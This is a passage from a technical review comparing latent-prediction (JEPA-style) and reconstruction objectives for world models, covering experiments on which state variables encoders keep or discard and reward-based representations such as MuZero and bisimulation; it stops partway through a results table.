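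The third premise is harder to defend for unanticipated tasks. One of Majumdar's examples is the face of the next person to come through an office door. Nobody can predict the face, but a robot may need to recognize the person once they arrive. Latent prediction uses essentially the same encoder for present and future frames, so dropping a feature from the predictions also drops it from the encoding of frames where it is visible. The encoder will probably keep a face, because it stays the same from one frame to the next once the visitor is in view. But it may lose a displayed number that changes at random in every frame, even if a future task depends on reading it. The fourth premise has a similar weakness, because the encoder may use the capacity it saves to record the wallpaper.

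Majumdar thinks it is still unclear whether predictable features are the ones useful for robotics. He cites DINO, an image encoder trained in a similar way, as strong evidence that they can be useful, since its features work well for many vision tasks.

Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, argue that a world model can plan with latents but should learn from observations. Their case has these main steps:

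1. Latent prediction has a perfect but useless solution, so it needs regularisers that are hard to tune and understand.
2. A model that must predict the next frame through a decoder can't do its best with a constant latent, as long as the next frames differ.
3. A small error between latents doesn't guarantee a small error in what the agent will observe.
4. Training should therefore compare predictions with real observations.

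Later work has weakened the first step. LeWorldModel has one regulariser and only one weight that needs much tuning, but it still doesn't control which information the encoder keeps.

The second step rules out total collapse, but the encoder can still lose individual variables. Xing and colleagues' loss compares the decoded prediction with the next frame. If the warning light is random, its current state doesn't help to predict its next state, so an encoder can drop it without raising this loss. A loss for reconstructing the current frame would penalize dropping the light. A pixel loss also gives little weight to small objects, even when they are predictable. The paired autoencoders had equal reconstruction errors but very different accuracies, which shows how much a model trained on pixels can still miss.

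For the third step, Xing and colleagues claim to prove that if the encoder approximately undoes the decoder, the latent error is at most the observation error plus a small constant. The theorem needs a further condition. For example, if an encoder multiplies a single number by 100 and the decoder divides it by 100, they undo each other exactly, but the latent error is 100 times the observation error. The inequality holds if the encoder never stretches distances.

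The broader point still holds because a model can predict a latent perfectly even when the latent omits the cup and its position. A supporter of JEPAs would reply that predicting latents is meant to ignore some errors. The two sides disagree about whether we can trust an encoder to ignore the right ones, and none of the theorems settles this.

Xing and colleagues also reply to LeCun that removing the decoder doesn't stop errors from compounding, because JEPAs still feed their own predictions back in during a rollout. To handle unpredictable detail, they propose a hierarchy in which a lower level models fine detail probabilistically and higher levels reason with more abstract codes. This could keep details that a single latent would drop, but the lower level would still have to learn them and the planner would need access to them.

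Majumdar expects video models, which predict frames, to dominate robotics for the next two or three years. They have a clear training target, and companies have strong commercial reasons to improve them. He would bet on JEPAs becoming a critical component over about five years, because he thinks their advantages will show in longer tasks. He also notes that a model can train on both objectives at once. Training would then put some pressure on the encoder to keep visible details that it can't predict, but how many it keeps would depend on its capacity and the weight of each loss.

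## Experiments in small environments where the true state is known

Theory predicts which variables an objective rewards an encoder for keeping, but a trained encoder may keep more or fewer. This is hard to check on ordinary video because nobody has a complete record of each frame's true state. In a small simulated environment, researchers know the whole state, so they can test whether a probe recovers each part of it. They can also change one property of one variable, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the encoder still keeps that variable.

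An experiment in a small environment where the true state is known can prove that an objective sometimes makes an encoder lose information a task needs, and it can identify the cause. It can't show how often this happens in natural data, because the researchers picked a variable that was likely to cause this failure.

### One unpredictable bit

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, built an environment around a single bit. Each frame is 12 by 12 grey pixels. The background is made of four wave patterns that shift in a fixed way at every step, and a 3 by 3 patch in one corner shows whether the bit is 0 or 1.

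The experiment varies two properties of the bit separately. The bit is controllable if the agent's action determines its next value, and exogenous if the action has no effect on it. It is relevant if the agent earns a reward for choosing the action that matches it, and irrelevant if the reward doesn't depend on it. Pendharkar trained the same encoder architecture with several objectives in each of the four conditions, then used a linear probe to read the bit from the frozen latents. The accuracies below are averages over three training runs, and guessing would score 0.50.

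| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Exogenous, relevant | Exogenous, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Latent prediction | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Latent prediction, with actions given to the predictor | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Latent prediction plus action prediction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Latent prediction plus reward labels | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

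When the bit is exogenous and relevant, the agent can't influence it but needs it for every decision. Encoders trained with any of the three objectives that used neither pixels nor rewards lost it.

To find out why, Pendharkar varied the probability that the bit stays the same from one frame to the next. At 0.5 the bit is random in every frame, like the warning light discussed earlier, and at 1.0 it never changes. The reward depends on the bit equally at every setting, so only the bit's predictability changes. In a second environment with larger images, the probe's accuracy with latent prediction rose from 0.61 at a probability of 0.5 to 1.00 at a probability of 1.0. With reconstruction, it was 1.00 at both. This is good evidence that low predictability can make an encoder drop a variable even when the reward depends on it.

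An encoder would also score 0.50 if it had collapsed. Pendharkar checked for this with the effective rank of the latents, which roughly counts the directions in which they vary. It starts from the latents' singular values, which measure how far they spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their total gives shares pᵢ, and

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

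Ten equal shares give an effective rank of 10, while two shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. The encoders that lost the bit had effective ranks between 38 and 42, so they had not collapsed.

But a high effective rank doesn't mean that a latent contains much information. Four numbers, one for the position of each wave pattern, describe the background completely. An encoder that has lost the bit can record only the background, so it can only reach a rank of about 40 by storing many different functions of those four numbers. This matches the earlier account of how predictable features fill spare dimensions. It also explains why enlarging the latent from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised the probe's accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56.

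The effective-rank check works less well in another of Pendharkar's environments, a simple grid world. The encoders that lost the bit there had effective ranks of about 3, below the 5 that Pendharkar requires to rule out collapse. Pendharkar attributes the low ranks to the simplicity of the images, which is plausible because a reconstruction encoder kept the bit perfectly with an effective rank of 3.3.

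Unpredictability can't fully explain why the encoder loses the bit. When the bit is controllable, its next value follows from the action, so a predictor that receives the action could predict it perfectly. The encoder still lost the bit, probably because it encoded predictable features of the background instead. Adding action prediction should have made the encoder keep the controllable bit, but accuracy averaged only 0.67 because one training run reached 1.00 while the others stayed near chance. So training may not reliably preserve a variable even when the objective rewards keeping it.

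Reconstruction kept the bit in every condition, but the test was easy. The latent had 128 numbers and the frame only 144 pixels, so the encoder had little need to discard anything. The patch also covered 6% of the frame, far more than a warning light would cover in a typical camera image.

Pendharkar, the sole author, used synthetic pictures and three runs per condition, and doesn't claim that V-JEPA or any other large pretrained model fails in this way. The small number of runs isn't a serious weakness for the result on plain latent prediction, because accuracy stayed close to chance across several latent sizes and environments.

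*Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (2026) makes a similar comparison with a more complicated state: 24 numbers that describe a simulated body's orientations, velocities and height. Linear probes recovered these with an average R² of 0.78 from a reconstruction encoder and 0.47 from a JEPA encoder, so the JEPA encoder still kept a good deal. The errors in predicting the next latent were almost the same, 0.19 for reconstruction and 0.21 for the JEPA. A team monitoring only this error during training would not have noticed that the JEPA encoder retained much less readable information about the body.

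### Reward grounding

The remedy in the last row of the table, which Pendharkar calls reward grounding, adds reward labels to the signals that train the encoder. The reward depends on whether the action matches the bit, so a model that has the action but not the bit can't predict the reward better than chance.

A small number of reward labels was enough to retain the bit. The training data contained 20,000 transitions, each a step from one frame to the next. With rewards attached to 1% of them, the probe reached an accuracy of 0.72. With 2%, or 400 labels, it reached 0.77, just above the 0.75 that Pendharkar counts as retaining the bit. With 5%, or 1,000 labels, it reached perfect accuracy.

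Grounding the encoder in reward is an easy remedy when the designer knows the task, but it doesn't protect against unanticipated tasks. When the bit was irrelevant to reward, the reward-grounded encoder lost it. If a later task rewarded matching that bit, an agent using the frozen encoder could do no better than guess. Reconstruction would have kept the bit whether or not it was relevant to the original reward.

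Pendharkar suggests that a small adapter trained with rewards might also recover the bit from a large frozen JEPA encoder. This could work if the latent still contains the bit in a form that is hard to read, or if the adapter also has access to the encoder's earlier layers, which may still contain it.

The behaviour in the training data can also help preserve a variable. An encoder trained to predict actions kept the exogenous bit with an accuracy of 1.00 when the agent's recorded actions mostly matched the bit, because knowing the bit helped predict the action. With random actions, the accuracy was 0.52. Recordings of skilled people may therefore help an encoder keep the variables those people responded to. They would not help it keep variables the people ignored, which an unanticipated task may well depend on.

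### Engine wear and fouling

In Pendharkar's environment, reward grounding kept everything the agent needed because one bit determined the reward. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* considers a more complex case, a jet engine simulator called TurboSens. The engine's hidden state consists of wear, which builds up slowly, and fouling, a layer of dust and deposits that masks the wear and that the agent periodically clears through maintenance. The agent sees only noisy sensor readings, but the researchers can compare its encoder's latents with the true wear and fouling.

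One encoder was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method that adjusts an agent's behaviour to collect more reward, and another with latent prediction. The PPO encoder tracked the fouling, because the agent had to react to it, but discarded the underlying wear. The latent-prediction encoder recovered wear better but was insensitive to fouling.

The latent-prediction result fits the earlier account of slow features, because wear changes little between readings, whereas fouling drops suddenly whenever the agent cleans the engine. The PPO result illustrates the danger of narrow objectives. An agent can earn a high reward for maintaining the engine while its encoder loses the condition that an engineer would probably ask about next.

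The researchers then combined the two methods by training an encoder with latent prediction, freezing it, and using PPO to train a policy on top of it. The combination did as well on the original reward as training everything with PPO, recovered wear better, and produced an encoder they could reuse for other tasks.

This success needs explaining, because a policy that must react to fouling shouldn't do well on latents that contain no trace of it. The frozen encoder may have kept some information about fouling despite appearing insensitive to it, or earning the reward may require less information about fouling than the PPO encoder stored. If the first explanation is right, the combination worked because latent prediction discarded less than the probes suggested. A policy could still fail at a task that depends on the exact amount of fouling.

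In *From Offline Trajectories to Online Adaptation*, Campese and Moschitti used the same method on the video game Pokémon Red. They trained a JEPA encoder on recorded play, using both the screen and the game's memory, then froze it and trained a policy with PPO. On 48 starting positions that the agent hadn't seen in training, this earned two to eight times as much reward as several alternatives, including one that continued to train the whole encoder. Freezing the encoder can therefore help, probably because it leaves less to learn from the new data. The new starting positions test whether the agent can handle unfamiliar situations, but they are weak evidence about whether the encoder kept the information a different goal would require.

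### Task closure and supervision rank

If a task depends on several variables, an encoder trained on a reward may learn only some of them. To measure how many it learns, we first need to count the variables in the task's closure, the smallest set that is enough to determine what the task requires and to predict the set's own future values. Suppose a robot must track the position of a swinging lamp. Predicting the lamp's next position requires both its current position and its velocity, and these two variables also determine its next velocity. The closure therefore contains both, even though the robot only has to track position.

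The supervision rank is the number of independent predictions that a training target requires. If L is a list of the closure's variables and the target is a set of weighted sums of them,

Y = UᵀL,

then the supervision rank is the rank of the weight matrix U. Suppose L contains four variables, L₁ to L₄. A reward equal to L₁ + L₂ has a supervision rank of 1. Adding a second target, 2L₁ + 2L₂, leaves the rank at 1, because anyone who knows the first target can work out the second. Adding L₁ − L₂ instead raises it to 2, and the two targets together determine both L₁ and L₂. Multiplying the reward's weight in the loss by ten makes a mistake more costly but doesn't add any new predictions.

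Researchers tested whether supervision rank matters in a synthetic environment with a four-part closure and many distractions. Their world model resembled DreamerV3, an agent that learns its latents partly by reconstruction. When they trained it to predict one reward-like number, probes recovered that number from the latent with an R² of 0.487 and the full closure with an R² of 0.099. If the four parts were independent and varied equally, one weighted sum could explain at most a quarter of their total variance, and a quarter of 0.487 is about 0.12, which is close to the measured 0.099. When the researchers supplied all four parts as targets, the R² for the full closure rose to 0.765.

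That comparison also changed how the model encoded its targets, so the researchers ran another in which they varied only the supervision rank. For each rank from one to four, the encoder recorded that many directions of the closure. A direction counted as recorded if a linear probe's score for it exceeded a preset threshold. Giving a rank-one target more weight still produced only one direction, and shuffling the targets between examples removed the effect. The pattern held when the model learned the targets through the part of the network that normally predicts value, although the R² for the full closure then reached only 0.545 with rank-four targets.

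So a designer who wants an encoder to support several tasks gains more from adding a different target than from putting more weight on an existing one. This agrees with the earlier theoretical point that an agent with varied goals must keep more information. But a reward can have a rank above one even though it is a single number. In Yu and colleagues' counting experiment, a single two-valued reward, combined with latent prediction, was enough to separate nine counts.

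Supervision rank also matters only for variables that the encoder would not learn from another training signal. In another environment, all four parts of the closure were visible in every frame. An encoder trained with reconstruction alone kept all four, and adding a reward or more targets did not change how many it kept. A model trained with a single reward target earned at least 90% as much reward as one trained with the full set. A narrow reward therefore does the least harm when reconstruction, or another general objective, already makes the encoder keep most of the variables it needs.

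### A hidden parameter that prediction never learned

An encoder may never learn variables that can't be seen in any single frame, even though the information is in its training data. For example, a single picture of a cup sliding across a table after a push doesn't show how slippery the table is, but a robot could work it out from how quickly the cup slows down over successive frames.

The same research included a case of this kind. One number in each observation followed roughly the rule

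xₜ₊₁ = θxₜ + noise,

where θ was fixed within an episode but differed between episodes. If x has a variance of 1, the average of xₜ × xₜ₊₁ over a long episode is θ, while a single value of x reveals nothing about θ. A simple regression on products of successive frames recovered θ with an R² of 0.81. The researchers then trained a world model to predict the next observation. Neither linear nor nonlinear probes could recover θ from any part of its state, even though one of the models had kept the current value of x almost perfectly.

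There was little pressure to learn θ during training because knowing it would have improved predictions of x by only 0.041 to 0.045 nats. Since x was one of seven quantities the model had to predict, this improvement was about a third of one percent of the total loss. Information that improves prediction this little can still be decisive for a task. For example, a robot that must slide a cup to the edge of a table without pushing it off needs to know how slippery the table is.

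The model could represent θ. When the researchers added θ as a training target, one run reached an R² of 0.78 on new episodes. Another run memorised the training episodes instead, but reached 0.73 after the researchers gave the new target ten times as much weight. They treat this analysis as exploratory because they ran it after a planned test had failed to find θ in the model's state, and because it covers one environment. In a different environment, a model trained without rewards did learn a fixed parameter from changes over time. Prediction can therefore teach an encoder such parameters, but it doesn't do so reliably.

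An encoder doesn't always use the information whose removal would raise the training loss most. In one test, a model could learn a parameter directly from a frame or indirectly from how the environment responded over time. The researchers expected it to rely on whichever source would raise the loss more if removed. It relied on the frame every time, even when removing the indirect source would have raised the loss more. Calculations of what an objective rewards, like those for the random light, may therefore not predict what an encoder will use when the same information is available from several sources.

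Whether a run learns a parameter also depends on chance. Near the point where models were just beginning to learn a parameter from changes over time, the researchers repeated the same training run 20 times with different random starting values. No run had passed even a low threshold of R² = 0.03 after 4,000 steps, but nine had after 16,000. If 45% of runs succeed, three runs will all fail about 17% of the time (0.55³), so researchers who ran only three could wrongly conclude that an objective never preserves a variable.

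### Physical representation laziness

The variables in the last few experiments were random, invisible in any one frame, or hard to separate from distractions. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) found that an encoder can also lose a brightly coloured object that the agent moves. They trained a small version of LeWorldModel on a scene with two balls. A white ball moves by itself and bounces off the walls, while a red ball moves only when the agent acts. The agent must bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one.

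Zhu and colleagues compared the distance between the latents of paired frames with the distance each ball had moved. The correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.001 for the red one. A linear probe's predictions of the white ball's position had a correlation of 0.997 with its true position, but for the red ball the correlation was only 0.16, and a nonlinear probe did no better. The red ball's position was therefore probably missing from the latent, not just hard to read from it.

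They call this physical representation laziness. The encoder leaves out physical facts that planning requires, even though it hasn't collapsed and still gives different latents to different frames. The latent had 128 numbers, far more than needed to record the positions and speeds of two balls, so limited capacity isn't a good explanation. More likely, features of the predictable white ball crowded out those of the red one, as probably happened to Pendharkar's controllable bit and to the moving dot in Sobal and colleagues' experiment. Replacing SIGReg with VISReg, a newer safeguard against collapse, didn't solve the problem.

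Their remedy is an auxiliary head, a small network trained to predict the objects' positions from the latent. Its training labels are bounding boxes, which give the centre, width and height of a rectangle around each object. If several balls look the same, their boxes have no natural order, so the head could predict the right boxes but list them in a different order from the labels. Summing the positions would make their order irrelevant but lose too much information. For example, balls at 2 and 8 on a line have the same total as balls at 4 and 6.

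Zhu and colleagues instead compute cos(ω·b) and sin(ω·b) for each object's box b at several fixed frequencies ω, then sum each over the objects. With a frequency of π/10, the sines for balls at 2 and 8 add up to about 1.18, while those for balls at 4 and 6 add up to about 1.90. The order of the objects still doesn't matter, but the two arrangements now have different targets. The head learns to predict 18 such sums from both the encoded and the predicted latents, and it can be removed after training.

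The head greatly affected planning. The table shows the share of attempts in which the red ball ended within one pixel of its target, for plans of four and eight steps.

| Balls that move by themselves | Without the head, 4 steps | With the head, 4 steps | With the head, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 92.4% | 62.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 81.2% | 29.4% |
| 6 | 1.9% | 67.2% | 13.0% |

With one white ball, the head raised the linear probe's correlation for the red ball from 0.16 to 0.997, while the correlation for the white ball fell only from 0.997 to 0.995. The encoder could therefore record the red ball with almost no loss of information about the white one, which makes the red ball's earlier absence more surprising. The head also worked with less accurate labels. When Zhu and colleagues added small random errors to the box edges, success with three white balls fell only from 81.2% to 75.9%.

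Although the latent contained the positions, the planner didn't necessarily make full use of them. A planner that measures only the distance to the goal may barely distinguish two frames that are almost identical except that the balls touch in one and narrowly miss in the other. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues kept an auxiliary head after training and used its predicted positions to penalise collisions. With five white balls, the share of plans without a collision rose from 79.8% to 90.6%, but overall success rose by less than two percentage points because the red ball tended to finish further from its target.

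On four standard tasks, the original LeWorldModel already succeeded in 66% to 91% of attempts, so severe laziness is evidently not universal. Adding the head raised success by two to five percentage points on each task. With 250 attempts per model, the standard error of each difference would be about two to four points if the attempts were independent. Chance could therefore explain any one of the gains, although all four are in the same direction. Low correlations between distances also aren't reliable evidence of laziness. On Reacher, the correlation without the head was 0.010, yet the model succeeded in 84.8% of attempts and a linear probe recovered the position of the arm's tip almost perfectly.

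Zhu and colleagues report that the head is especially useful when training data are limited. When they trained on progressively smaller parts of the same PushT dataset, the head continued to improve success until there was too little data for it to help. The benefit makes sense because a position label directly trains the encoder to record where an object is, whereas latent prediction provides only indirect evidence that the object matters. However, someone has to decide in advance which objects to label.

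The head also restores only what its labels describe. In the task where a robot arm moves a cube, a bounding box gives the cube's position and apparent size but little information about which way it is facing. With or without the head, the linear probe's correlation was over 0.99 for the cube's position and about zero for its yaw. If the arm later had to line the cube up with a slot, the head would give it no better information about the cube's angle.

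## Reinforcement-learning agents facing distracting input or new rewards

A probe can show that an encoder has lost the angle of a cube, but not how much that loss will hurt an agent's performance. Reinforcement-learning experiments measure this more directly, because researchers can change one part of a task and see how much reward the agent still earns. Discarding information usually helps when only the background changes, but it can leave the agent unable to do the new task when the reward changes.

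### Irrelevant moving backgrounds

Much of the evidence in favour of discarding comes from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies that an agent must make walk, run or balance. Researchers replace the standard plain, still backgrounds with bouncing balls or ordinary video but leave the body, actions and rewards unchanged. An agent that learns by reconstructing images then has to reconstruct the background too, which takes up capacity it could use to represent the body.

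An early remedy was deep bisimulation for control, which Zhang, McAllister and colleagues proposed in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2021). It turns bisimulation, the rule that merges states with equal rewards and equal transitions, into a distance. For any two frames, training pushes the encoder towards

distance between latents = |r₁ − r₂| + γ × distance between the predicted next latents,

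where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards and γ is the discount factor. If a runner has the same pose in front of two different videos, the rewards and the futures are the same, so the target distance is zero and the video drops out of the latent. If the rewards are 0.2 and 0.9 and the next latents are 1 apart, the target with γ = 0.99 is 1.69. The formula also has an obvious weakness. If every reward in the data is zero, an encoder that gives every frame the same latent satisfies it perfectly.

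In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021), Fu, Yang and colleagues trained two world models that together had to reconstruct each frame. One also predicted the reward, while an adversarial loss kept the other from predicting it, so the background tended to end up in the second model. Training the second model takes extra computation, but a team that kept it might be able to use the background information for unanticipated tasks.

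*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) describes how later work refined this split. One method, Denoised MDPs, sorted information by whether the agent controls it and whether it affects reward, and kept only what met both conditions. A later method, IFactor, came with a theory showing that an agent needs all the reward-relevant variables, including those it can't control. For example, a driver has to see the traffic lights even though he or she doesn't control them. Pendharkar's exogenous bit is also relevant to reward but outside the agent's control.

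*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) discards information before it reaches the encoder. It divides each 64 by 64 pixel frame into an 8 by 8 grid. A small network uses the previous latent to give each cell a weight between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the cell's pixels by that weight. The rest is DreamerV3, except that the decoder reconstructs the dimmed image rather than the original. A penalty on the average weight trains the network to dim as much as possible. This penalty alone could black out the whole frame, so Islam and Huber also train the encoder to predict the agent's actions.

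They tested six tasks with plain backgrounds and with a random natural image behind the body at every step. The scores are total rewards averaged over five training runs.

| Task | DreamerV3, plain | TaskSense, plain | DreamerV3, random images | TaskSense, random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 849.2 | 865.0 | 124.6 | 140.3 |
| Cheetah Run | 885.0 | 754.9 | 267.3 | 401.6 |
| Hopper Hop | 265.8 | 220.9 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
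| Walker Stand | 976.8 | 977.1 | 965.6 | 972.2 |
| Walker Walk | 963.0 | 958.8 | 737.8 | 893.8 |
| Walker Run | 723.9 | 474.0 | 286.2 | 531.2 |
| Average | 777.3 | 708.4 | 397.0 | 490.2 |

Random images reduced DreamerV3's average score by almost half, and TaskSense recovered about a quarter of the loss. Nearly all of that gain came from Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Walker Run. Neither agent performed well with random images on Cartpole or Hopper.

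On plain backgrounds, TaskSense scored about 15% lower than DreamerV3 on Cheetah Run and a third lower on Walker Run, although Islam and Huber say that the two match. TaskSense did better on Walker Run with random images than without them, which suggests that its scores vary a good deal for reasons unrelated to the background.

On Cheetah Run, the learned weights were high on the cheetah's legs and low on its torso. That works for running, but if a later task depended on a mark on the torso, the encoder would receive only a dimmed version of it. The weights also come from the previous latent, before the agent sees the new frame, so if a person walked into a corner the agent had been ignoring, the encoder might barely register the person. Islam and Huber also acknowledge that the details that reveal an action may not be the ones that matter for long-term reward.

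*Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) removes the decoder from Dreamer, the predecessor of DreamerV3. The agent has to use its current latent and its next few actions to pick out patches of the real future frame from among patches of other frames. Li compared this agent with the original Dreamer and with an agent trained by latent prediction, on three tasks with three training runs each. All three agents also learned to predict reward.

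With plain backgrounds, the agents reached about the same final performance. With coloured balls bouncing behind the body, the latent-prediction agent failed on all three tasks, while the contrastive agent matched or beat Dreamer on two. With full-colour natural video in the background, the contrastive agent clearly beat both other agents on every task.

Li suggests that the latent-prediction agent encoded the motion of the balls instead of the body. A bouncing ball is easy to predict, so this agrees with the earlier experiments in which predictable features displaced the ones that mattered. It is less clear why the contrastive agent avoided the problem, because the positions of the balls should also help it recognise the right future frame. Li's explanation is that the balls don't help consistently in every patch, but the experiments don't test this. Li also recalls that a contrastive version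 of Dreamer, tested in 2020, did worse than reconstruction on most tasks. The advantage of dropping the decoder seems to depend on how distracting the background is.

In all these experiments, the task stays the same and never depends on the background, so the scores can only show the benefit of discarding.

### Value equivalence and MuZero

A stricter way to discard is to keep only what helps to predict rewards and values. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020), is the best-known example. It learns from stretches of its own past play:

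1. The encoder turns the recent observations into a latent.
2. The predictor takes this latent and the action that the agent really took, and outputs the next latent and a reward. It then repeats this from its own output, for five steps in total.
3. At each step, a third network reads the latent and outputs a value, meaning the total future reward it expects, and a probability for each possible action.
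4. Training adjusts all three networks together so that the rewards match those received, the values match estimates of the later rewards, and the probabilities match the actions that a tree search preferred.

MuZero's loss is the sum of its errors in predicting reward, value and policy over all the unrolled steps. The loss doesn't compare the predicted latent with the latent of the real next frame, and MuZero has no decoder. If a detail of a chessboard or a game screen never affects reward, value or the choice of action, the loss doesn't train MuZero to keep it.

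*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) explains when such a model is good enough. Take a policy π and a function v that gives a number to each state. A one-step update combines them:

T_π v(s) = expected value of [ r + γ v(s′) ],

where the agent chooses its action in state s by following π, receives r and arrives in s′. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if it gives the same update as the environment for every combination of the two. Larger sets leave fewer acceptable models. If the sets contain every policy and every function, only an exact model of the environment remains.

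Suppose a push is equally likely to slide a cup 10 cm or 30 cm, and a model predicts that it always slides 20 cm. If v is the distance the cup has moved, the model gives the correct expected value of 20. But if a new task rewards the robot for moving the cup more than 25 cm, the true probability of success is one half, while the model predicts zero. The model was exactly right for the old task and would have remained so however much data the robot collected on it.

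He, Moerland and colleagues found in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating policies it had not seen in training. This limits how much the agent can improve by planning further with the model. It is also a problem for unanticipated tasks, because a new reward usually calls for a new policy. However, some of the error could come from the predictor rather than the encoder.

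### Reward-predictive and value-predictive latents

An encoder can learn from rewards in a less restrictive way. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call a latent reward-predictive if it is enough to predict the expected reward after any sequence of actions. In symbols, there must be functions g_t such that, for every state s and every sequence of actions,

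E[ r_t | s, a₁, …, a_t ] = g_t( latent of s, a₁, …, a_t ).

A value-predictive latent only has to predict the expected total reward under one policy, whereas a reward-predictive latent has to predict the rewards for any actions the agent might take, including bad ones.

*Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) describes an agent that moves around a 3 by 3 grid and earns a reward for entering the right-hand column. Moving right is always the best action, so an encoder that keeps only the best action can merge all nine cells. To predict rewards for any sequence of moves, the encoder has to keep the column. In a second task, the reward is in a different column and a barrier is in a different place. The agent can learn when to go left or right in this task if its encoder kept the column, but not if it merged all the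 cells.

*Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (Hlynsson and Wiskott, 2021) uses a similar grid to motivate training encoders on reward prediction. The reward-predictive encoder still discards the row in both versions, so it would fail, like the others, on a third task that rewarded the agent for reaching the top row.

Lehnert and Littman tested the idea on two larger mazes with 100 cells, in which the agent fails to move 5% of the time. They compressed the first maze to 50 latent states in two ways and reused the results, unchanged, in the second. One method merged neighbouring cells, which roughly preserves the information needed to predict rewards. The other merged cells with about the same optimal values. Values fall with distance from the goal, so this method merged two opposite corners that were equally far from it. In the second maze, those corners need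 different actions. The agent using latent states based on value didn't finish the second maze within 5,000 steps, while the agent using latent states based on neighbouring cells finished quickly.

They then repeated the test with learned latents of 50 numbers. For each amount of data from the second maze, they drew 20 datasets and counted how often the agent found a policy that reached the goal in at most 22 steps. With reward-predictive latents, the agent often succeeded from small datasets and needed less data than an agent that treated all 100 cells separately. With value-predictive latents, it almost never succeeded. Both encoders had the same number of latent dimensions, so whether discarding information helped on the new task depended on which information was discarded.

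Lehnert and Littman's combination-lock experiment also shows where reward-predictive latents fail. The lock has three dials of five digits each, giving 125 states. During training, the right-hand dial is broken and spins at random, and the agent earns a reward for setting the other two dials to four. A reward-predictive encoder can ignore the broken dial, which leaves 25 latent states. The first test changed the winning digits and reversed the direction of the left dial. The agent with reward-predictive latents learned this lock almost as fast as an agent with a hand-made encoding that ignored the broken dial. The agent with value-predictive latents learned more slowly than an agent with no compression at all.

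In the second test, the middle dial spins at random and the right-hand dial is part of the combination. An agent whose encoder ignores the right-hand dial cannot tell whether the lock is set correctly, even if the encoder predicted rewards well during training. A designer who knew only about the first test would have had good reason to make the encoder ignore that dial.

The averages in the definition can also hide differences. Lehnert and Littman describe one state that leads to a reward of 0.5 at every later step, and another that leads with equal probability to a reward of 1 at every later step or 0 at every later step. The expected rewards are the same, so a reward-predictive latent may merge the two states. An agent that later had to guarantee some reward would need to tell them apart.

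In both the mazes and the locks, the new task needs information that the value-based encoder discards. The results don't show how often this happens in large agents.

### Adding other training signals

Anand, Walker and colleagues tested larger agents in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021). They added self-supervised objectives to MuZero, so its latents had to account for observations as well as rewards, values and actions. On Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, this improved performance on new levels, especially when combined with planning and more varied training levels. On Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm has to do new manipulation tasks, the same objectives didn't always help.

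A new Procgen level changes the scenery and layout but not the aim of the game. The extra objectives helped most reliably where the task stayed the same, so the experiment only modestly supports the view that broader training prepares an agent for new tasks. Keeping more information can't help if the agent fails for another reason, such as never having learned the movements the new task requires.

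There is also evidence that training on one reward can help with another task. In *Masked World Models for Visual Control* (2022), Seo, Hafner and colleagues trained encoders with masked reconstruction and reward prediction. Predicting reward on one manipulation task improved how well the state could be read from the latent on a different one, which makes sense if both tasks depend on where the gripper and the object are. Because the encoders also learned by reconstruction, the result doesn't show that reward prediction alone would have been enough.

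Newer agents mostly combine signals in this way. DreamerV3 learns from both reconstruction and rewards. TD-MPC2, a 2024 agent without a decoder, trains its latents to predict later latents, rewards and values. Purely reward-driven encoders are therefore less common than they were in 2020.

### High reward from an inaccurate model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, test this with a strict standard. They call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions:

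1. Predicting the next latent gives the same answer as letting the real action happen and encoding the result.
2. Different states of the environment get different latents.

The first condition is f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a, where r(s) is the latent for state s, f is the real transition and f̂ is the predictor. A collapsed encoder meets this condition, so the second condition is necessary. The second condition doesn't allow the encoder to discard any of the state, so an unfaithful model may still be good enough for every task that anyone wants.

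Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures the first condition. The predictor starts at the beginning of a recording, receives the recorded actions and runs on its own output for H steps. LRC is the R² between the predicted latents and those the encoder computes from the real frames. Perfect prediction gives a score of 100%, and always predicting the average latent gives zero. Nonlinear probes trained to read the positions and velocities measure the second condition.

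Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider applied these tests to DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple tasks. In Pendulum the agent swings up a pole, in CartPole it swings up a pole by moving a cart, and in Reacher it moves a two-jointed arm to a target. They trained four copies of each model on images and four on the true state. The table shows the CartPole results at 10 steps, with velocity error given as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels.

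| Model | Input | LRC | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 2.3% |
| DreamerV3 | Images | 63.8% | 9.5% |
| DreamerV3 | Images and true velocities | 37.9% | 8.1% |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 1.2% |
| TD-MPC2 | Images | 29.6% | 11.5% |
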